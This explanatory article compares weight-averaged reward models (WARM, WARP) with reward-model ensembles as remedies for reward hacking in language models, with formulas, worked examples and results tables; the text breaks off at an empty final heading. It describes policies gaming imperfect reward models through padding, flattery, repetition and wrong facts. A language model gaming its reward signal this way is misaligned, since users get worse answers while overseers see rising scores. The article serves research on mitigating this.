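# Johan Ferret's work on weight-averaged reward models compared with research on reward-model ensembles

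## What reward hacking is and how it is measured

Reward hacking, also known as reward overoptimization, is a failure in machine learning in which a system's score on a measure of quality keeps rising while the quality itself stalls or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. This makes language models prone to reward hacking, because the reward model makes mistakes and training steers the language model towards them. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) lists faulty language, padding and flattery among the results.

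*WARM*, short for weight averaged reward models, also proposes a remedy for reward hacking: training several reward models and averaging their parameters into a single one. An older remedy, called an ensemble, keeps the reward models separate and combines their scores. Alexandre Ramé is the lead author of *WARM*, and Johan Ferret is the last of its seven authors. In the sequel, *WARP* (2024), Ramé, Ferret (the second author) and colleagues average the language models themselves. Everyone on both papers was at Google DeepMind. On a personal web page, Ferret describes a doctorate in reinforcement learning at Google Brain and Inria Lille, and later work on Google's Gemini and Gemma models.

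In October 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured reward hacking in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In October 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, tested whether combining the scores of several reward models reduces it. *Helping or Herding?*, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, followed in December 2023 and examined the errors that all the models in an ensemble share. *WARM* came out in January 2024.

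### From preference pairs to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give a clear early example of the procedure in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They first fine-tuned a language model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts to get a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They showed paid labellers a post with two summaries and asked which was better. Then they took a copy of the SFT model, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained this model on the labellers' choices. They released 64,832 of these comparisons.

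The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical assumption about contests. It ties the chance that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂, for a prompt x, to the difference between their scores r:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Writing y⁺ for the response that the labeller chose and y⁻ for the other, training minimises the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

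loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the reward model gives both responses the same score, the predicted chance that the chosen response is preferred is one half, and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the chosen response 2 points higher, the chance is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, while if it scores it 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and researchers have to fix a zero point by convention.

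The human preference labels used to train reward models are unreliable. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Wrong labels are called label noise, and a reward model can learn them along with the right ones.

### Optimising against the score

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. The first is reinforcement learning. The language model, called the policy, starts as the SFT model and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This repeats over thousands of steps. The second is best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training. The SFT model writes n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest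 score.

Both methods move the policy away from where it started, and the usual yardstick for the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = the average, over responses y that the policy writes, of log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) and π_SFT(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the SFT model assign to response y given prompt x. The KL is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the SFT model would rarely write. It is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used.

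In reinforcement learning, developers normally subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that the policy maximises the average score minus λ times the KL. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model saw in training, where the model's scores are more trustworthy. The policy's KL depends heavily on λ. In two of their runs against the same reward model, it reached 3.8 with λ = 0.10 and 19 with λ = 0.05. Ramé and colleagues stress in *WARP* that a strong penalty may also keep the policy from making real improvements that the reward model could have taught it.

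For best-of-n, researchers long computed the KL as log n − (n − 1)/n. That gives 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512, so each extra nat requires nearly three times as many samples. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, whose true KL never exceeds 0.69 nats for any n. The formula stays close when each response is very improbable compared with the number of samples, as with long free-form answers, so the older best-of-n plots remain usable.

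*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares picking the highest-scoring response to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. The top-scoring response among thousands is likely to be good, but it is also likely to be one that the reward model overrates. This overrating matters more as the number of candidates grows.

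### The measurements of 2022

Detecting reward hacking requires a measure of quality separate from the reward being optimised, and human judgments are too expensive to collect at every step of optimisation. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

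The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. One example used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small proxy of 12 million parameters. With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model rated at 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes and swirling debris, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes that the gold model rated above "A sponge". Results for single questions are erratic in this way, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

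Those averages followed simple formulas. With d for the square root of the KL, and R for the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α sets how fast true quality improves at the start, and β sets how strongly the decline counteracts that improvement. Both values differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted a run up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold near the start.

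Larger reward models did better. As the number of parameters grew, β shrank smoothly, while α in reinforcement learning hardly changed. More data also helped once a proxy had more than about 2,000 comparisons; below that, it barely beat chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters started out better than one of 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

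Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most runs and varied it in one set. In that set, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, like early stopping. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, the penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model but does not improve the reward model itself.

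Gao and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why the curve bends. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Then a fixed share of every gain in proxy reward is real (half of it, if the noise and the gold reward have equal variance), so this noise lowers α but never makes the gold reward fall. They attribute β, and most of the fall, to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

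The paper acknowledges a weakness in the experiment. The gold model is a stand-in for human preferences, so the experiment cannot detect any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. The proxies also resembled the gold model in architecture, and human judgment may not resemble a reward model so closely.

### What later work changed

Gao and colleagues never found a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias supplied one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). They showed that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). While K is small, the gain grows as √K, which is d, matching the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw. Once K passes log M, the best attainable gain stops growing, and further optimisation only risks overshooting. The KL budget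 should therefore grow with log M, which means adding only about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons.

Their test used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square-root-of-log curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The square-root curve fit better than the plain logarithm for the larger proxies. The trend held, with a slightly looser fit, when noise changed a third of the labels. This law describes how high the peak can be and does not replace the 2022 formulas for the decline after it.

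In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) also found this rise and fall in methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### Delay and removal

The best-of-n formula can quantify what a remedy achieves. The curve R = d(α − βd) peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL of 6.25, with a gain of 1.25. The gain falls to zero by d = 5. If a better reward model halves β to 0.1, the peak moves to d = 5, a KL of 25, with a gain of 2.5.

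| α | β | d at peak | KL at peak | Gain at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | none | none | no limit |

Halving β only delays reward hacking, because true quality still peaks and then falls, although the peak is higher and comes after more optimisation. Removing reward hacking would mean that true quality never falls, however hard one optimises, and in this formula that requires β = 0. The same is true of the reinforcement-learning formula, since its peak, at d = e^(α/β − 1), is finite for every positive β. Regularly retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons also only delays the fall. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, k rounds of retraining would add βd log k to the gain, which moves the peak k times further out.

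Reward hacking can in principle be removed. Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall of true reward inevitable in their abstract, but their theorem shows that, for best-of-n and some related methods, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once, so steady improvement remains possible. The outcome depends on the kind of error in the reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are independent of true quality and extreme errors are rare enough, relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no ceiling of its own. If extreme errors are more common, a policy can get an enormous proxy reward at almost no KL and be no better than the model it started from. The scores of two open reward models they examined mostly looked like the case where extreme errors are rare,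 but they doubted that errors are independent of quality in practice, and the guarantee of improvement does not hold without independence.

It is hard to tell from an experiment whether a method has removed reward hacking or only delayed it. In the example with β = 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 samples per prompt. With β = 0.1, the peak would come at roughly 200 billion. A researcher who stopped at n = 60,000 would see the gold reward still rising and could easily conclude that reward hacking was gone. Reinforcement learning is a more demanding test because the policy can keep moving for as long as training continues.

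## Combining the scores of several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons still make somewhat different mistakes. Prediction ensembles use a fixed rule to combine these models' scores into one proxy reward. The hope is that if one model overrates a response, the others will not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* was the first study to try this against reward hacking in language models. Its abstract claims that, for best-of-n sampling, combining the scores cautiously "practically eliminates overoptimization".

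### Three rules

Write R₁, …, R_k for the scores that k reward models give the same response. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

- Mean: R = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k
- Worst-case optimization: R = the smallest of R₁, …, R_k
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization: R = mean − λ × variance, where the variance is the average of (Rᵢ − mean)²

The λ here weights disagreement between the models and is separate from the λ that weights the KL penalty.

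Suppose four reward models score a bad answer 0 and a fifth scores it 5. The same five models score a good answer 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0.

| Rule | Bad answer | Good answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.8 | Bad |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.6 | Good |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 0.6 | 0.80 | Good |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −1.0 | 0.79 | Good |

The mean shrinks the fifth model's error to a fifth of its size, which is not enough here. The minimum is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the response, but it also gives a low score to a good answer that a single model underrates. None of the rules helps if all five models give the bad answer a 5, because the variance is zero and every rule returns 5.

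Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules come from one formula:

R = −τ log(average of e^(−Rᵢ/τ)).

A very large τ gives the mean, and a τ close to zero gives the minimum. The variance rule with λ = 1/(2τ) approximates the full formula and is exact when the scores follow a normal distribution, which they do not in the example. With τ = 1, the full formula gives the bad answer a score of 0.22, while the variance rule gives it −1, which is below the minimum of the five models' scores. The rule would apply the same penalty to a good answer that one model rates unusually highly. Five scores also give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%.

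Reward scores have no natural zero point, so one model's scores can be offset from another's, which also complicates taking the minimum. If one model's scores were all 10 points below the others', it would always supply the minimum, and the other four models would have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

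### The experiment

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, using open models and data. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. The researchers also made a noisy copy of this dataset by swapping 25% of the labels, because human labellers disagree on about a quarter of pairs.

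They trained five reward models on the full dataset at each of three sizes: 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples.

Validation loss on held-out comparisons did not predict which reward models were fragile. Among the 44-million-parameter models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. A developer who trains only one reward model cannot tell from its validation loss whether it is fragile, which is a practical reason to train several.

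For best-of-n, the researchers used values of n up to 12,500, or about 8.4 nats of KL. Generating and scoring that many responses for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 chips. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps, and usually ran it for 3,000 steps.

### What improved

In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter models, ensembles reached a final gold reward about 30% higher than the average single model's when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

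Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in a reward score, because the score's zero point is arbitrary. With noisy labels, the ensembles' chosen responses beat a single model's on about 58% of prompts, whichever rule combined the scores. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance rule. Most of the benefit at the end of the best-of-n runs therefore came from using several models, and combining their scores cautiously added little.

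Using a cautious rule to combine scores mattered more in reinforcement learning. With noisy labels and the smallest reward models, policies trained on the mean won 51% of comparisons against policies trained on a single model, while those trained on the minimum won 58% and those trained with the variance rule won 59%. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered its final performance.

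The variance rule also helps by limiting disagreement among the reward models. With noisy labels, training against the mean raised the variance among the five models' scores about 2.5-fold, as the policy moved towards responses that some of the models overrated. Under the variance rule with λ = 0.1, the variance rose by only about 20%.

Four models did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little. A formula in Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, helps to explain why the gains flatten. If each model's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the error of the mean has variance

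σ² × (1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k).

If ρ is 0.5, for example, the variance of the average is 0.67σ² for three models, 0.63σ² for four and 0.60σ² for five. It never falls below 0.5σ², however many models are averaged.

### Whether the ensembles eliminated overoptimization

The best-of-n runs cannot show that overoptimization was eliminated, because they stopped at 8.4 nats. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at a KL of 6.25 nats. Reducing β by just 14% would move the peak past 8.4 nats, and the experiment would show no decline. Even with single models, overoptimization was difficult to observe within the best-of-n budget, so Coste and colleagues used noisy labels when they reproduced the results of Gao and colleagues.

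Reinforcement learning moved the policy further, and the gold reward still fell when the researchers left out the KL penalty, so in their runs combining the scores only delayed the fall. Adding the penalty prevented it, but Gao and colleagues had found that a penalty can act like early stopping, so the policy may have stopped moving before the gold reward peaked.

Coste and colleagues extended one set of runs to 10,000 steps, saw the gold reward hold steady, and concluded that the risk of overoptimization was gone. However, those runs kept the 0.01 KL penalty. Under a fixed penalty, a policy tends to settle where any further gain in proxy reward would be smaller than the added penalty, so training longer may not move it further. The same run without the penalty would have been a harder test.

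Stopping the policy early, at a safer point, explains only part of the benefit. With small penalties, the cautious ensembles clearly outperformed single reward models at the same setting, so they also improved the proxy reward itself.

Eisenstein and colleagues object to how the curves were drawn. Coste and colleagues recorded KL and reward during training, so each point on a curve is a partly trained policy. Longer training might find a policy with a higher reward at the same KL, so the curves may not show the best available trade-off. Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained a separate policy for each penalty, roughly to convergence. The 10,000-step runs partly address this objection, but only for one size of reward model and one penalty.

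The gold model is another weak point, because its rewards are useful only to the extent that it detects the policies' errors. One test prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model named the right airport but then repeatedly called it "a major hub". The policy trained with the variance rule avoided the repetition but put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

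Afrin and Shihab proved that independent noise in a gold model looks exactly like an error shared by every member of the ensemble, and that it doesn't change the measured disagreement between members. Researchers using a single gold model therefore can't distinguish its mistakes from those the ensemble members share. Afrin and Shihab recommend checking against two different kinds of judges, such as an exact verifier and a separate model.

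Randomly swapped labels are also less harmful than human error because they do not consistently favour any kind of answer, while people might consistently prefer longer ones. Eisenstein and colleagues used human-labelled data and reached what they call "more negative conclusions" about eliminating overoptimization. They also found that taking the minimum score worked worse overall than the other rules.

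Coste and colleagues used the phrase "practically eliminates" only for best-of-n. In reinforcement learning, they said, ensembles reduce overoptimization but need a small KL penalty to prevent it. They also called for replication on other datasets and larger language models, and left open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep retraining the reward models on fresh human feedback.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) reported a discouraging replication in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness*. They compared the variance rule with ordinary reinforcement learning using a single reward model. The table gives the percentage of responses that a gold model rated above a reference answer.

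| Task and policy | SFT model | Single reward model | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

On summaries, the ensemble did worse than the single reward model every time. On instructions, the single reward model made the policy worse. The ensemble prevented most or all of that damage, but the policy ended up roughly where it began.

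The comparison was hard on the ensemble, which had three members instead of five, each smaller than the single reward model so that the total size was about the same. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single run, and the researchers were promoting a rival method. Still, the summary results suggest that a developer with limited computer memory may do better with one large reward model than with several small ones.

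### Cost and cheaper variants

An ensemble of k full-sized reward models needs about k times the training, memory and scoring compute of a single one. Five reward models of 7 billion parameters each take up about 70 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, on top of the memory for the policy. Coste and colleagues argue that an ensemble takes relatively little compute, because fine-tuning five copies of an existing model requires far less than pretraining a larger one. But after training, all five models must still score every response for as long as the ensemble is in use. WARM merges the models into one, so only one model has to score each response.

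Some ensembles share most of the network among their members. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) puts three scoring layers, or heads, on one shared 1.3-billion-parameter body and uses the lowest of the three scores. In reinforcement learning, this reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models, with less memory and training time. The shared model needed one pass through the training data, compared with the three used for each separate model.

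Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the members differ throughout the network. It freezes the pretrained model and adds a small trainable correction to its weight matrices, often amounting to less than 1% of the model's parameters. Each member has its own set of corrections. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary LoRA members gave poor estimates of uncertainty, probably because they were too alike. They added a training term that pushes the corrections apart, and lowered the reward by a multiple of the standard deviation of the members' scores. This reduced overoptimization. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads.

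The newest side-by-side test is *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich. It compared small heads on a frozen body, LoRA ensembles and two other methods on three preference datasets. No method was consistently best, and the size and prior training of the starting model mattered most. Heads on a frozen body did well when the body had already been trained as a reward model, but fell behind LoRA when the body was a general-purpose language model. *RewardUQ* measured the models' accuracy and how well their confidence matched it, but did not train any policies, so its results do not establish which variant is hardest to exploit.

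## Averaging the weights of reward models

WARM avoids running several reward models, as an ensemble does, by averaging their parameters, or weights, into a single model. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy came from model soups, a 2022 method for averaging image classifiers. According to their slides on the project, Ramé applied it to reward models as a student researcher supervised by Ferret and Nino Vieillard.

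### Building the averaged model

The recipe has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model into an SFT model, saving copies (checkpoints) along the way.
2. Add a final scoring layer and train that layer alone while the rest of the network stays frozen. This step is called linear probing, and all the reward models start with the same probed layer.
3. Fine-tune M reward models on the same comparisons, with small differences between the runs.
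4. Average each parameter across the M models: φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M.

Each run goes through the comparisons in a different order. The learning rate varies between 0.00001 and 0.0001, and the dropout rate (the share of the network's units that training randomly switches off) is 5% or 10%. The runs can also start from different SFT checkpoints, which Ramé and colleagues saved after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps. They named this variation Baklava because, in a diagram, the runs fan out from the SFT model and meet again at the average, forming a diamond.

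The runs have to differ, since averaging identical models changes nothing. The researchers also tried averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run, which takes less compute. This worked less well because early checkpoints were less accurate and late ones were too similar to one another.

For the main experiments, they trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on 92,000 pairs of summaries written by other language models. WARM with M = 6 averages the weights of the six most accurate.

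### Linear mode connectivity

It is surprising that averaging weights works at all. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b. It multiplies the input by 4 whether a = b = 2 or a = b = −2, but averaging those two sets of weights gives a = b = 0, so the averaged network always outputs zero. Large networks have a huge number of equivalent weight settings, because reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. Two networks trained from scratch can therefore learn similar things and still produce a useless network when their weights are averaged.

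Fine-tuning usually avoids this problem. Models that start from the same pretrained network stay close enough together that the points between them also work well. This property is called linear mode connectivity. For two reward models φ₁ and φ₂ and any λ between 0 and 1, it requires

accuracy of (1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂ ≥ (1 − λ) × accuracy of φ₁ + λ × accuracy of φ₂.

If two models rank 76% and 75% of pairs correctly, for example, the model made by averaging their weights equally should rank at least 75.5% correctly. This pattern has been observed but not proven. It fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights, so WARM, unlike a prediction ensemble, cannot combine models with different pretraining.

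Ramé and colleagues checked the property on four pairs of reward models, and it held each time. The gains were less than one percentage point on an accuracy of about 76%. In their slides, they note that averaging weights matched or beat averaging scores except when they skipped linear probing. Without that step, a randomly initialised scoring layer distorts the features beneath it early in fine-tuning.

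### Why averaging weights differs from averaging scores

If the reward models' weights are close together, the score of the weight-averaged model is close to the average of the individual models' scores, because a network's output changes roughly in proportion to small changes in its weights. On this view, WARM is just an approximation to the mean ensemble that takes less compute.

Ramé and colleagues argue that a second, smaller difference also favours averaging weights. Their argument uses a two-layer toy model in which the first layer detects features of a response and the second turns them into a score. Each training run learns a given feature with probability p, and a run that learns it has it in both layers.

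In a prediction ensemble, a share p of the models respond to the feature, so its average contribution is p times its strength. Averaging the weights instead scales the feature by p in each layer, so its contribution in a two-layer network is p² times its strength. With L layers, it would be p^L times.

Suppose three features are equally strong. Every run learns to reward length, 90% of runs learn to reward real quality, and 20% pick up a piece of noise from the training labels.

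| Feature | p | Share of the ensemble's score | p² | Share of the averaged model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 47.6% | 1 | 54.1% |
| Quality | 0.9 | 42.9% | 0.81 | 43.8% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 9.5% | 0.04 | 2.2% |

Averaging the weights nearly removes the noise, but the share of length rises from about 48% to 54%. The calculation depends only on how often training finds a feature, not on whether people value it. Averaging would therefore shrink a useful feature that only a fifth of the runs learned, as it does the noise, and keep the full weight of a bias that every run learned.

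The p² result holds in the limit of infinitely many models. For a finite number M, the same assumptions give an expected weight of p² + p(1 − p)/M. The noise feature would then have an expected weight of 0.12 with two models, 0.067 with six and 0.056 with ten, so most of the reduction comes from the first few models.

The toy model makes strong assumptions. Every input contains all the features, and the features do not overlap. Each run learns a feature completely or not at all, and its final layer is the best possible one for the features it has learned. Real reward models that share a pretrained network learn most features to some degree. Their weights also differ only slightly, and in that case averaging weights gives nearly the same result as averaging predictions. The toy model is therefore a better guide to the direction of the difference between the two methods than to its size.

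To test the prediction, the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels and compared a model made by averaging two reward models' weights with an ensemble that averaged the same two models' scores. The weight-averaged model agreed with the swapped labels less often, which suggests that it had memorised fewer of them. It was also slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs. It was as accurate as the ensemble or slightly more accurate on held-out pairs of the same kind. Its advantage was largest on summaries from other language models, where it was at most about two percentage points.

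Ramé and colleagues conclude that prediction ensembles do not improve robustness to label noise. This conclusion is too strong, because Coste and colleagues had found that ensembles helped more when a quarter of the labels were wrong. An ensemble may memorize the wrong labels on its training examples and still make smaller errors on new responses, where its members' mistakes differ.

### The experiments on summaries

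The main experiments used Reddit posts and summaries from the dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, but with new preference labels. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, generated these labels using the method of *RLAIF* (2023), by Harrison Lee, Ferret and colleagues. It read a post and two summaries, reasoned step by step and chose the better summary. It judged each pair in both orders to offset any tendency to favour the first summary.

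The reward models were PaLM-XXS models and the policies were PaLM-XS models. Ramé and colleagues give their sizes as 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the labeller's as 340 billion. A separate PaLM-XS reward model supplied the control reward. It was larger than the proxy reward models, was pretrained differently, and ranked 80.1% of the 92,000 test pairs correctly.

The researchers tested best-of-n sampling up to n = 8 with a PaLM policy and n = 1,000 with T5. The average of six reward models earned the highest control reward, ahead of the average of two, the two-member ensemble and the two best single models. The summaries it chose beat randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time. Quality was still improving at n = 1,000 (about 5.9 nats of KL), so these runs don't show whether WARM delays a decline in quality.

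Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further, to KL values of several hundred nats. In the best-known result from these runs, a policy trained for 3,500 steps against the average of six reward models beat one trained for 3,000 steps against the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, with PaLM-L as the judge. The researchers chose the 3,500-step policy because it had the highest control reward. The SFT model lost 99.8% of comparisons with the WARM policy and 98.5% with a policy trained on a single reward model.

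Averaging more models also kept the control reward high for longer. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the drop in control reward but did not raise its peak, possibly because the four added models were less accurate. Even with WARM, the control reward eventually fell as the KL divergence grew, so averaging delayed reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

The best KL penalty was weaker for WARM than for a single reward model. A policy trained against the averaged model could move further from the SFT model before quality fell, so a penalty tuned for a single reward model would have kept it too close to the SFT model.

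### Limits of the comparison

The 79.4% figure compares WARM with a single reward model, so it does not show that averaging weights beats combining scores. The fair comparison is between WARM and the prediction ensemble with two reward models each (M = 2), because the ensemble never had more than two members, a limit Ramé and colleagues attribute to computational reasons. Using the same two reward models, WARM did better than the ensemble in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the ensemble's control reward was well below WARM's.

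This is good evidence that averaging weights can do more than save computation. But these experiments didn't compare an average of six reward models with an ensemble of six, and Coste and colleagues had found ensembles of four noticeably better than ensembles of three. The ensemble also used only the mean, not the minimum or the variance rule.

Comparing an average of six models with a two-member ensemble is still reasonable for a developer with a fixed amount of computation for scoring. The averaged model needs half as much computation per response. Training six models takes three times as much computation as training two, but it is done only once.

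A bigger concern is that PaLM-L both labelled the training data and decided which policy had won. If it favours some style of summary, the reward models can learn that bias, the policies can exploit it, and PaLM-L will count the result as an improvement. The control model provides a second check, but it is also a language model, and no people rated the summaries. The researchers call human preferences the ideal test and say that they used AI labels because these were cheaper.

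Ferret and his colleagues also ran a best-of-n test in the style of Gao and colleagues, in which the control model both labelled the training data and measured quality. WARM again came out ahead. They emphasized this version less because relabelling the data changed how much the reward models differed from one another.

The ranking step also favoured reward models that could handle the kind of text the policies would later write, because its 92,000 pairs came from PaLM-XS models, including some already trained with reinforcement learning. The best single model had the same advantage, which keeps the comparison fair, but a developer without such a dataset might choose worse models to average. Accuracy was also an imperfect guide, since the second-ranked model did better than the first in one best-of-n test.

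### Averaging the policies

WARP, which Ramé and colleagues describe as a response to WARM, averages the weights of policies at three stages.

The first stage changes the KL penalty. Normally the penalty measures distance from the fixed SFT model. WARP measures it from a moving average of the policy's own weights, which it updates at every training step:

θ_avg ← 0.99 × θ_avg + 0.01 × θ_policy.

The anchor follows the policy with a lag, so the penalty still discourages sudden changes but lets the policy move further over a long run.

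The second stage merges policies from separate training runs. Two runs change the starting weights by δ₁ and δ₂, which are nearly at right angles to each other. If these changes are equally long, their ordinary average, (δ₁ + δ₂)/2, is only about 71% as long as either one, which leaves the merged model closer to the starting weights. WARP instead uses spherical interpolation, which gives about 0.71δ₁ + 0.71δ₂ and preserves the full length. The merged policy earned a higher reward than either original, at a slightly higher KL.

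The third stage moves the merged policy part of the way back to the starting weights:

θ = (1 − η) × θ_start + η × θ_merged, with η usually 0.3.

Moving back reduces the KL proportionally more than it reduces the reward. The resulting model then becomes the starting point for another round of all three stages.

The researchers tested WARP on Gemma 7B, an open Google model, with two runs per round. They compared the resulting model's answers with those of three rival models, scoring each comparison from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better).

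| Policy | Mistral 7B v1 | Mistral 7B v2 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with the moving anchor | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The moving anchor alone did no better than the released model, so the gains in these comparisons came from the merging stages and the repeated rounds. After three rounds, WARP also raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 55.6 to 66.8. The three rounds took 46,000 training steps in total, compared with 9,000 for a single run.

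These results do not show whether WARP reduces reward hacking. The researchers trained against the largest reward model they had, which left no stronger one to serve as a control, and most of their curves plot the proxy reward. They warn that this reward model is accurate only near the SFT model. The comparisons with rival models are a better check, and WARP's results in them stopped improving after the third round. That could be the start of reward hacking or the limit of what WARP can achieve.

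### Use in released models

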